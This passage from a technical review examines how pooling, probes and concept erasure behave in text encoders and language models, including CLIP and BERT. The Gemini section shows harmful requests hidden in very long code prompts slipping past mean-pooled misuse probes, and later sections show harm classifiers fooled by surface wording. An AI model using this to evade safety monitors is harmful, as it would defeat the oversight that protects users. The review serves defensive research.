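Pooling alone cannot explain these failures. Kamath and colleagues also trained a T5 encoder with mean pooling so that a decoder could rebuild captions from its vector. A new decoder then recovered 92.9% of the test prompts. One vector of 1,024 numbers is therefore enough to encode sentences of this kind, and CLIP's training apparently did little to make its encoder keep the relations in a form that the decoder could use.

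Exact matching is a harsh test, however. Rebuilding "three shrimps" as "three of shrimp" counts as a failure, although the number is correct. Even for prompts as simple as "a cat", the decoder was right only 33% of the time with the large version of CLIP. It often failed because it added details common in web captions.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) got a much more favourable result with linear probes in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They used descriptions of two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. For each kind of object, they trained a probe to predict that object's attribute (colour, in this example) from CLIP's pooled text embedding. On three artificial datasets, the probes were between 99% and 100% accurate on unseen combinations, compared with 12% or 25% for guessing.

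When CLIP was given a picture and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped, it picked the correct one only 50% to 56% of the time, which is about chance. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that the text embedding records which attribute belongs to which object, but that the comparison with images doesn't use this information. A learned linear transformation of the text embeddings improved the matching, which supports this explanation.

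Their control weakens the probe result somewhat. They trained a text encoder to recognise all the attributes without training it to link them to objects, and a probe on its embeddings still reached 85%, perhaps because the embeddings keep some trace of word order. The gap between 85% and 100% is therefore more meaningful than a high score alone.

Both studies are probably right about what they measured. A probe trained on thousands of descriptions from one template has to find a single attribute, while Kamath and colleagues' decoder has to recover every word of an unfamiliar sentence. The poor matching result is relevant to a search engine or an image matcher that compares CLIP embeddings directly, but a filter that trains its own probe may be able to recover the information. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) tries to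 fix the problem in the encoder itself by training it so that a frozen decoder can write alternative captions from its pooled embedding.

### Which token features reach the average

Reconstruction treats the embedding as a whole. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, instead split it into features of the tokens that went into it. They approximate each token vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

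token vector at t = sum, over all features k, of z(t, k) × dₖ

Here dₖ is the direction for feature k, and z(t, k) is how strongly the feature is active at token t. Because mean pooling is linear, the pooled embedding s has the same form, with each feature's activation averaged over the sentence:

s = sum, over all features k, of (average of z(t, k) over all tokens) × dₖ

The contribution of a feature is its average activation multiplied by dₖ · s, which measures how much the feature points in the same direction as the sentence vector. The formula shows how averaging dilutes each feature. A feature with an activation of 8 at five tokens out of 200 has an average of 0.2, the same as a feature with an activation of 0.2 at every token, and the two patterns cannot be distinguished from the pooled embedding.

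Tehenan and colleagues applied this to about 20,000 sentences and an encoder from the MiniLM family, with a dictionary of 64 features. They trained the dictionary to predict grammatical labels as well as to rebuild the token vectors. Features for nouns, proper nouns, verbs, subjects, objects and the main word of the sentence contributed most to the pooled embedding. Punctuation contributed little. Two other features had limited influence, one active mostly at numbers and the other mostly at adjectives such as "technical" and "major".

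If the same holds elsewhere, an adjective like "naked" could contribute little to a prompt's average even when it determines whether a picture is acceptable. But the evidence is thin. Nouns and verbs are among the most common words, so their totals may be large partly because there are so many of them. The features describe grammar, not topics such as violence, and the detailed results come from one encoder. A small contribution can also remain readable, as with the harm axis that held 1.2% of the variance in the PCA example.

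### Dilution in very long prompts

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which limits how much dilution can occur. The clearest measurement of dilution comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a text-generating model that accepts about a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They hid harmful requests in very long prompts of mostly program code, placing them at the start, at the end or before the last block of code. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

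The probes differ in how they combine information from the tokens. The linear probe averages its token scores, exactly as in the formula for mean pooling. The attention probe passes each state through a small MLP, then uses several heads to compute weighted averages over the whole prompt. The windowed attention probe computes such averages only within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest:

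window score at t = (sum, over the ten tokens j up to t, of aⱼ × sⱼ) / (sum, over the same tokens, of aⱼ)

probe score = highest window score in the prompt

Here sⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is its attention weight. In the example with five tokens at +8, a ten-token window that contains all five would have a plain average of +3, however long the prompt is.

| How the probe combines tokens | Trained on long prompts | Harmful requests missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
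|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all scores | No | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest value of a running average | No | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | No | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | Yes | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention in windows, highest window | No | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest token score for each head | No | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| The same, with 20 heads | No | 0.0% | 82.14% |
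| Trained with attention, then used with the highest token score | No | 0.0% | 43.97% |

The mean-pooled probe missed nearly everything. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so with the scores from the earlier example it would raise the average by only 0.001. Kramár and colleagues set the detection thresholds on short prompts. A threshold chosen for long prompts might have caught a few more requests, but averaging leaves very little signal to detect.

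The two linear probes in the table, which were trained the same way, show most directly that pooling caused the misses. Instead of averaging over the whole prompt, the second probe used the highest value of a running average in which each new token counts for half. Misses fell from 99.13% to 1.73%. So a linear probe could find the requests in the hidden states at individual tokens, but averaging over the whole prompt hid them.

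Attention over the whole prompt helped only slightly until Kramár and colleagues trained it on long prompts. It then missed the fewest requests of any probe that rarely raised false alarms, so the design can handle long prompts. But that training cost 22 times as much, and the windowed probe did nearly as well without it. Kramár and colleagues describe attention weighting as prone to false alarms on long prompts, but in their results the probe trained on short prompts raised none and failed by missing requests instead.

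Taking the highest token score nearly eliminated misses but flagged between 7.76% and 82.14% of harmless prompts. If errors were independent, a detector that flags a 900,000-token prompt because of any one token would need to be wrong on fewer than about one token in 90 million to keep false alarms below 1%. However, when the researchers trained a probe with windowed attention and then used it with the highest token score, it had a miss rate of 1.73% and flagged only 1.85% of harmless prompts. The worst figures may also partly reflect chance in training, because results for some of the maximum-based probes varied widely between training runs.

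*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) also attributes false alarms to pooling that lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result, which is a particular problem when experts use alarming technical terms for ordinary purposes. The paper instead averages the several highest-scoring windows of tokens rather than using only the top one. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because neighbouring windows overlap and one striking word can still raise the scores of several.

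Pooling is probably not the only reason harmful content is harder to detect in long texts. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three language models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. The models answered in words, with no pooled embedding or probe, but found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the input grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens. The lists mixed unrelated sentences at random, so the effect may differ in ordinary documents.

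## Whether one prompt vector separates harmful from harmless prompts

CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, so a harmful phrase cannot get lost among 900,000 tokens as it did in the Gemini experiment. Researchers still disagree about whether CLIP's pooled embedding, also called the EOS state, separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, even when they study the same encoder, the large version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wang and colleagues, who built AEIOU, found considerable overlap between the two kinds of prompt in a PCA plot and used the attention heads instead. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues found clear clusters and built a working filter that uses only the pooled embedding.

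### Three sources, three clusters

Qi and colleagues plotted three groups of prompts, each from a single source. The harmless group came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of image descriptions from web pages. One harmful group came from a dataset called META and consisted of ordinary sentences. The other came from an attack program called MMA, and most of its prompts don't read as sentences. The groups formed separate clusters under PCA and two nonlinear mapping methods.

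The researchers also measured distances between the groups in the full 768 dimensions, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are vectors from one group, y and y′ are vectors from the other, and k measures how similar two vectors are. MMD is zero when the groups have the same distribution. It was 0.496 between the captions and META, 0.993 between the captions and MMA, and 1.000 between the two harmful groups.

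The two harmful groups are the furthest apart, though they should be close together if harm were the main thing separating these clusters. The META prompts are closest to the harmless captions. The distances seem to follow how the prompts are written more than what they ask for. Both harmful groups may still share a direction that the captions lack, but MMD does not test for one.

The number of sources could also explain why one map shows clusters and the other shows overlap. The averages of three groups always lie in a plane, so two components can show all the differences between those averages. AEIOU's collection has ten sources, whose averages can differ in up to nine directions, and a flat map can't show most of those. Both maps can therefore be accurate pictures of the same kind of vector.

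Qi and colleagues give another reason for using the EOS state: in every prompt they checked, the EOS token attended to the other tokens more than any other token did. The causal mask largely guarantees this, since no earlier position can attend to the whole prompt. They also report that deeper layers focus more on content words, but on ordinary captions the share of attention on these words rose only from 81.3% to 82.1%.

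### How well the SafeGuider filter works

The filter is a three-layer neural network that takes the EOS state as input and outputs a safety score. Qi and colleagues trained it on about 80% of a dataset of 9,275 captions, 8,585 META prompts and 2,000 MMA prompts. The loss averages the errors on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so neither class has more influence because it is larger.

| Test prompts | Source used in training | Error |
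|---|---|---|
| META, sexual | Yes | 2.05% missed |
| META, other harms | Yes | 1.34% missed |
| MMA | Yes | 1.12% missed |
| I2P, sexual | No | 5.48% missed |
| I2P, other harms | No | 1.40% missed |
| Conceptual Captions | Yes | 0.70% flagged |
| MSCOCO captions | No | 0.15% flagged |

The EOS state contains enough information to tell these collections apart, and the filter also works on harmful prompts from a source absent from its training data. These results make it hard to claim that pooling has mixed the signal beyond recovery.

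The test on new harmless prompts was much easier, since the MSCOCO prompts are image captions like the harmless ones used in training. The filter made fewer errors on them than on the captions it was trained to accept. A network that had only learned to recognise captions would produce the same result. Some of the harmless training captions contain alarming words, such as one about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones", but *SafeGuider* does not report a separate error rate for them.

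False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the test set-up. The filter GuardT2I flagged 7.8% of MSCOCO captions in AEIOU's evaluation but 47.7% in SafeGuider's, where it also flagged 72.8% of Conceptual Captions. AEIOU had removed captions with sensitive words and chosen thresholds on its own training data, which may account for much of the gap.

SafeGuider's network is nonlinear and could in principle separate groups that a linear probe cannot, so its success does not establish that harm is linearly decodable from the EOS state. This caveat matters little if the clusters are as compact as the maps suggest, because when three group averages do not lie on one line, a flat boundary can divide any one of them from the other two. A linear probe would have settled the question with little extra work, but Qi and colleagues do not report one.

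Claims about linearity need checking even when the classifier is small compared with the model it reads. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that safety information is linearly separable in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-generating model. Its probes have 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on one of the model's 4,096-number states would have 4,097. Their F1 scores, which penalize both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, were 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others. The probes evidently found something useful, but these scores do not show that a linear probe would have found it.

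### Harmful phrases and their neighbours

Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the pooled embedding of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, as part of a wider study of how harmful meanings are arranged there. They used seven categories of harm: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. They used a language model to generate 30 words or short phrases for each category, along with two sets of harmless phrases. One set covered ordinary topics such as food and animals. The other had 150 phrases on topics close to harm, including combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies and butchery.

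The classifier trained to separate harmful phrases from ordinary ones caught 94.5% of unseen harmful phrases. It also flagged 3.4% of ordinary phrases, but it flagged 27.0% of ordinary phrases on subjects close to the harmful ones. Park and colleagues read this as evidence that harmful and permitted meanings share directions.

That explanation is plausible, but the training data could produce the same error. Apart from a few phrases that appear on both harmless lists, the data contained no nearby phrases labeled harmless, so training did little to teach the classifier to tell surgery from gore. Suppose the embedding has one axis for injury and another for clinical settings. Gory phrases average 2 on the injury axis and 0 on the clinical one, medical phrases average 1.5 and 2, and ordinary phrases average 0 on both. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.4 on each axis. A probe trained on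 gory and ordinary phrases would use only the injury axis. With a threshold of 1, it would catch 99% of gory phrases and wrongly flag 89% of medical ones. Subtracting the clinical score from the injury score and keeping the same threshold would still catch 96% of gory phrases and flag fewer than 1% of medical ones, but it would raise the share of ordinary phrases flagged to 4%. Training that included many medical phrases could lead the probe to this second rule. The two meanings would be entangled for a linear probe only if the embedding had no such second axis.

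The phrase lists are also an imperfect test. "Bleeding" counts as harmless because it is listed under medical emergencies, but the encoder never received that heading. It might represent "first aid for a bleeding wound" quite differently. Other phrases on the nearby list, such as "museum" and "camera crew", have little to do with harm, and at least seven of the 150, including "doctor" and "cooking", also appear on the ordinary list. The 27.0% probably averages over phrases with very different error rates.

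### Coverage and selectivity

The rest of the study concerns removing harmful meaning. Some safeguards try to do this by finding a few directions that contain it and subtracting the components of every prompt's vectors along those directions. All weighted sums of k such directions form a subspace of rank k. Park and colleagues asked whether one subspace could capture all harmful meanings (coverage) while leaving harmless ones alone (selectivity).

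For coverage, they first checked whether two separate samples of phrases from one category gave the same subspace. They compared subspaces by their overlap, which is 1 if two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles:

overlap = (1/k) × (sum of the squared entries of UᵀV)

The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace. For harmful categories, the overlap averaged 0.34 with five phrases in each sample and 0.56 with ten. For harmless categories, it averaged 0.37 and 0.62, so a harmful category is about as hard to identify from a short list of phrases as a harmless one.

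The average subspace overlap was 0.028 between different harmful categories, 0.021 between unrelated harmless ones and 0.076 between groups of dog breeds. Random subspaces of the same ranks would overlap by about 0.010. The harmful categories therefore vary in largely different ways.

But before comparing the categories' subspaces, Park and colleagues centred each category on its own average, which removes the information a detector would use. Suppose every violent phrase and every sexual phrase has a value of +1 on a harm axis, while violent phrases vary along a second axis and sexual phrases along a third. After centring, the harm axis disappears and the overlap is zero, yet a threshold on the original axis would detect both categories perfectly. Low overlap is thus compatible with the classifier's 94.5%. Removal has to deal with everything in the vector that carries harmful meaning, not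 just the one direction a filter needs to separate the classes.

The last coverage test fitted a subspace to six categories and applied it to the seventh:

transfer ratio = (share of the seventh category's squared vector length inside the subspace) / (the same share for the six categories)

The ratio stayed well below 1, and raising the subspace's rank did not bring it up to 1. The ratio is low partly because the subspace was fitted to the same phrases used in the denominator. The six categories have 180 phrases in total, so a subspace of rank 180 could contain all of them exactly, regardless of their meaning. Using new phrases from the same categories would make the comparison fairer.

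Park and colleagues argue that a safeguard would have to remove a great many directions, since the effective rank was about 22 for a single category and 187.47 for all seven together. These figures are weaker evidence about harm than they appear, because both are close to the limit set by the number of vectors. Thirty centred vectors can span at most 29 directions, and 210 can span at most 209, so a larger sample would probably have given a higher figure. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. Seven categories with an effective rank of 22 can contribute at most 154, and the differences between their averages at most 6 more, so the paper's formula should give no more than about 160 for all seven together.

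The evidence for selectivity is stronger. The researchers subtracted a pooled harmful subspace from the embeddings, then measured how far each phrase had moved and how many of its ten nearest neighbours it had kept. Harmful phrases changed most, phrases on nearby subjects came next, and ordinary phrases changed least. Removing more directions changed both kinds of harmless phrase more. Removing 187 of the 768 available directions, about a quarter, would inevitably cause some change, but that alone would not explain why phrases on nearby subjects changed more than ordinary ones. T5 and a larger CLIP model showed the same general pattern.

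### Harm or wording

A probe can separate a set of harmful prompts from a set of harmless ones without using harm at all. The most direct investigation of this used models that generate text, not text encoders. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, a different group from AEIOU's) trained classifiers on the last token's state in the last layer of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each classifier was trained on one harmless dataset and one harmful dataset. It was over 98% accurate on unseen prompts from those two datasets but failed on prompts from other datasets.

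The table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly for three of the models. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

| Model | Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8 | 90.6 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
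| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The classifiers did reasonably well on new harmless prompts but misclassified most new harmful ones as harmless. Simple word statistics had worked almost as well as the classifiers on the original datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines how typical each word or short sequence of words is of each class, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

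Wang, Wei and colleagues then tested the effect of sentence form directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in four datasets while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original prompts still labeled 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o expressed the same harmless content in different sentence patterns, the classifiers labeled 83% to 100% of it as harmless.

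This is strong evidence that form influenced the classifiers, though the rephrasing changed more than form. A language model also wrote Alpaca's instructions, so GPT-4o's versions may have resembled the harmless training data in general style. Individual words also influenced the classifiers, which flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts contain alarming words by design.

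### What the collapse implies

Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They found similar failures with three kinds of classifier, with early, middle and late layers, and with models before and after instruction training. But they always trained the classifiers on one harmless and one harmful dataset, so a classifier could separate the training data using any consistent difference between the two.

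A classifier that guessed evenly between the two labels would be right about half the time, so being wrong on 98% of HarmBench prompts suggests that the probe learned a rule that consistently mislabels them. One possibility is that the rule separates questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions and Alpaca contains instructions, while the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to label questions as harmful would therefore label most of those requests as harmless.

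An example shows how little such a failure reveals about the states. Suppose harmful prompts average +1 and harmless ones −1 on a harm axis, while questions average +3 and instructions −3 on a form axis, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. In training, every harmful prompt is a question and every harmless prompt an instruction. The best linear probe is then:

score = harm value + 3 × form value

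The probe is 99.9% accurate on such data. Harmful instructions have an average score of 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe detects only 0.6% of them. The harm axis has not changed, and a threshold on it would still classify 84% of prompts correctly. Training on data with both kinds of sentence in both classes would make the probe learn that axis.

The example also shows why the choice of measure matters. Harmless instructions average −10 on the same score, so a random harmful instruction still scores higher than a random harmless one 67% of the time, even though nearly all instructions of both kinds fall below the threshold. Studies often report this probability, called AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC can stay reasonably high even when accuracy at a fixed threshold drops sharply.

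When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models labelled between 96.5% and 100% of prompts correctly on two harmless and two harmful datasets. The models can evidently work out the answer, but they may do so only once asked. This result therefore does not show that the state at the end of the original prompt already contained the answer in a linear form.

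### Probes that transfer better

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on XSTest itself, again using models that generate text. XSTest pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same alarming words, such as "kill" applied to a computer process and to a person. Tsatsos kept each pair of prompt types in the same group, trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best classifier that used only the text.

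On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Training on only 450 prompts may be one reason, even though the pairs were well designed.

A probe can beat a word-based classifier and still rely on wording. A language model gives related words related states, whereas a classifier that counts words or letter sequences learns little about a synonym it has never seen. *Structured but Silent* (2026) therefore added a stronger comparison, a classifier on sentence embeddings. Its probes predicted which capabilities a request would need, not whether it was harmful. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the accuracy of the probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94% to 60%. The word-count classifier reached 39% on those requests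 and the sentence-embedding classifier 37%. The probe relied considerably on surface cues, but it also used information that neither text-based classifier captured.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), the most substantial reply, varies the training data by using 13 benchmarks and holding out each in turn for testing. Earlier work by Fomin had found that this stricter test lowers AUC by 0.08 to 0.16, a serious drop but far from a total collapse. On HarmBench, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.81, whereas Wang, Wei and colleagues' classifiers for a Llama model of the same size had recognised at most 29% of HarmBench prompts. The two studies used different layers and measures, so more varied training data may explain only part of the difference.

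David and Fomin also added a short instruction after the user's text, asking the model to classify that text, and read the model's state at the end of the instruction. This raised the HarmBench figure to 0.91. With three models on nine benchmarks of harmful prompts, it improved 22 of 27 results. On Llama, the average gain was 3.8 points with the labels "malicious" and "benign" and 3.6 with the meaningless labels "A" and "B". Appending an unrelated fact made almost no difference.

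On Gemma 4 12B, the instruction raised the AUC for transfer to an unseen source from 0.74 to 0.93. David and Fomin found that it made harmful prompts from different sources differ from harmless ones in more similar directions. Llama and Qwen already reached 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction. These results suggest that some states support a fairly general distinction. But meaningless labels also worked, so it is unclear what the distinction is, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

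The instruction lets the model compute something new before the probe reads its state. CLIP lacks a comparable ability to follow instructions, so this method is unlikely to work on its EOS state. More representative training data could help either kind of model.

### Dilution, entanglement and unrepresentative data

A filter may miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones for different reasons, which call for different remedies. One possible cause is dilution, in which pooling weakens a signal that was clear at a few tokens. To test for it, a researcher can surround the same harmful phrase with increasing amounts of harmless text. If a probe on individual token states still finds the phrase but a probe on the pooled embedding no longer does, pooling is causing the failure.

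A probe trained on unrepresentative data can fail even if the vector separates harmful from harmless prompts. To test for this, one can keep the encoder and the kind of probe unchanged, train on more varied examples, and see whether errors on new sources fall. The labels need as much care as the texts. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmless captions to include harmful concepts, then checked the resulting captions and images separately. Treating every generated pair as harmful would have given wrong supervision for 47.7% of pairs. Their figures imply an error rate of 17.2% for the captions alone, which would add substantial noise to a text probe's training labels.

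*InGuard* (2026), a system from Alibaba, comes with a benchmark that avoids some of these problems. A vision-language model wrote all the prompts from real images, so the harmful and harmless ones were produced the same way. Some of the harmless prompts are close to a risk category, and prompts derived from the same image never appear in both training and test data. InGuard grades prompts using the image generator's own text embeddings. Its safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% is for the whole system, which also edits some embeddings and checks images during generation, so it does not show how well the embeddings alone separate harmful from harmless prompts.

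Entanglement is the hardest of these causes to establish because the others must be ruled out first. The prompts must be short enough that dilution is minor, and the training data must include many harmless examples close to harmful ones. If a linear probe still confuses harmful and harmless prompts, their meanings are entangled for linear probes, although a nonlinear network might separate them.

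A first test on CLIP could use Park and colleagues' phrases, adding half of the 150 nearby phrases to the training set as harmless examples and keeping the other 75 for testing. With 75 phrases, an error rate of 27% would vary by about 5 points by chance, so a fall to the 3.4% seen for ordinary phrases would be easy to recognise. Such a fall would suggest that the training data had caused the errors. If the error rate stayed near 27% and harmful phrases were still detected as well as before, that would be much better evidence of entanglement than the original result.

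## Testing location by changing the hidden states

Even a probe that could distinguish surgery from gore in new prompts would show only that the distinction can be read from the encoder's hidden states. To find out whether an image generator relies on the values the probe reads, a researcher has to change them and check whether the image changes.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and both average +1 for prompts with nudity and −1 for other prompts. Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second 0.5. The generator uses only the second. Because the first number is less noisy, the best linear probe gives it 25 times as much weight, so the probe relies almost entirely on a number that the generator does not use.

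If a prompt has the state (1, 1), setting the first number to zero leaves the picture unchanged. Replacing the second number with −1, the value from an ordinary prompt, removes the nudity from the picture, although the probe still detects it. The first change is an erasure and the second is a patch, and most interventions on hidden states are versions of these two.

### Erasing a property from BERT

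The simplest erasure projects out a probe's direction by subtracting the state's component along it. AEIOU's edit does this to each head's contribution when β = 1. The probe's weighted sum is then zero for every text, but a different probe may still succeed. In the toy model, projecting out the best probe's direction turns (1, 1) into about (−0.04, 0.96), so the generator still receives 96% of the original signal.

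Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the step:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project out the directions it uses.
3. Train a new probe on the edited states.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

In the toy model, the second round finds what is left of the signal and removes it, and the picture changes.

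Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They erased one property at a time from BERT-base's final hidden states, then measured how often the output layer still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also tried giving the property's true label back to the model and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

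The table gives percentages for a version of the task in which BERT can see the word it has to name. Before any erasure, BERT named the word correctly 94% of the time.

| Property erased | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
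| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Erasing the 12 parts of speech caused a drop 28 points larger than random removal did, which is good evidence that the output layer uses something along those directions. Erasing phrase boundaries did no harm, even though they were easy to decode.

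Erasing grammatical relations lowered word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop in the table, but the control, which removed 738 random directions, lowered it nearly as much. Elazar and colleagues conclude that these relations are important for word prediction, but this comparison doesn't support that conclusion. When they hid the target word from BERT, INLP removed 820 directions, although the hidden states have only 768 dimensions, and erasure and random removal both left accuracy at 4.7%.

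The results for the 12 parts of speech are more convincing because the errors were specific. When the target word was hidden, erasure reduced accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. It also made BERT predict words like "rotate" and "say" where the text had "and" and "of". Random removal did not change accuracy on determiners.

A positive result supports the conclusion that later computation depends on something along the removed directions, which may be the property itself or something correlated with it. A null result is less informative because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, other copies of the information or other routes through the network can preserve the behaviour. Erasure with linear probes also leaves behind any information that only a nonlinear probe can find.

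### Erasing from one layer at a time

Elazar and colleagues also erased part of speech from a single layer and let the remaining layers run. When BERT could see the word, later layers largely restored what the erasure had removed. Probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points after an erasure in any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 after one in the upper layers. Erasing a property at one layer therefore does not remove it from the whole encoder. The later layers may have recovered part of speech from other tokens or from nonlinear traces at the same token.

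The same experiment measured how much erasing a property at each layer hurt word prediction. With the word visible, part of speech mattered most at layer 11, where erasing it lowered performance by 41 points, although a probe could recover it with over 80% accuracy at every layer. With the word hidden, it mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes recovered it accurately only towards the final layers. The layer where a probe did best was therefore a poor guide to the layer where BERT depended on the property. Tenney and colleagues had placed part of speech early in BERT's pipeline from probe results.

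### Erasing less

INLP can remove far more than necessary. In the earlier LDA example, the class means differ equally on a length axis and a harm axis, but length is far noisier, so the first probe relies almost entirely on harm. After INLP projects out that probe's direction, a new probe can still score 54% by using length, so INLP removes length as well and leaves nothing.

*LEACE* (2023) instead gives a formula for erasing a concept in one step. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it makes the smallest average squared change of any method of its type that prevents linear prediction of the concept, and for a yes-or-no concept it removes at most one direction. With two classes, the formula simplifies to:

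new state = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · d)] × d

Here μ is the average state, d is the difference between the class means, and w is the LDA direction. The formula subtracts [(w · d) / (w · d)] × d = d from that difference, so the means become equal. In the example, LEACE subtracts roughly the prompt's harm value from both axes. This changes length by about 1, compared with a standard deviation of 10, so nearly all the information about length remains.

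If the researcher knows the label of every text, *LEACE* describes an even smaller edit. For two classes of equal size, the edit subtracts half of d from each harmful state and adds half of d to each harmless one.

Classes with equal means can still have different distributions. Suppose that after the edit every harmless prompt has the value 0 on some axis, while nine in ten harmful prompts have +1 and the tenth has −9. Both classes average zero, so a probe trained with cross-entropy loss learns to ignore the axis. Yet a threshold at 0.5 would classify 95% of prompts correctly if the classes were equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that measures based on ranking, such as AUC, can also differ from chance when the class means are equal.

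### Readable grammar and correct grammar

In BERT, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much erasing a property hurt performance (rank correlation 0.09), though six properties are too few to establish much. A larger study without interventions, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models judge grammar better when a probe can recover more grammatical information from their hidden states. It covered 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most generate text, but the set also includes encoders such as RoBERTa and several sizes of T5.

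Their main probe predicts a sentence's grammatical tree. It learns a matrix B so that the squared length of B × (state of one word − state of another) matches the distance between the two words in the tree, counted in links. The researchers build a tree by joining the words along the shortest predicted distances, and they score the probe by the share of true links that this tree contains. They trained the probe on parsed newspaper text and, for each model, used the layer where it did best.

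The test of grammatical judgement was BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" with the same sentence ending in "donates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical version a higher probability.

Across the 32 models, the probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Two other syntax probes did no better. The relationship was significant in only one of the 13 areas of grammar, agreement between pronouns such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because a control probe trained only on similarities between word meanings also predicted accuracy on one grammatical task.

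They then examined individual sentences in four difficult sets. For the pair about the guests, the probe should find the link between "guests" and its verb. The researchers counted how often the results matched, with the probe finding the link and the model choosing correctly, or both failing. In three of the four sets, the results matched in 40% to 60% of sentences for most models. If a probe found the link in 70% of sentences and a model chose correctly in 60%, and the two were unrelated, their results would match 54% of the time.

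These results make probe accuracy a poor way to rank models by grammatical ability, but they do not show that the models make no use of the structure the probe finds. Overall BLiMP scores fell in a fairly narrow range, which makes a relationship between probe accuracy and BLiMP score hard to detect with 32 models. A model might also use grammatical structure in a layer or form that the best probe does not capture. Testing whether a model uses the structure requires intervening on its hidden states.

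### Putting one text's state into another

Patching replaces part of one run with the corresponding part of another. To test whether CLIP's state at "woman" carries nudity after layer 5, a researcher could:

1. Run "A naked woman stands on the beach" and save the state at "woman" after layer 5.
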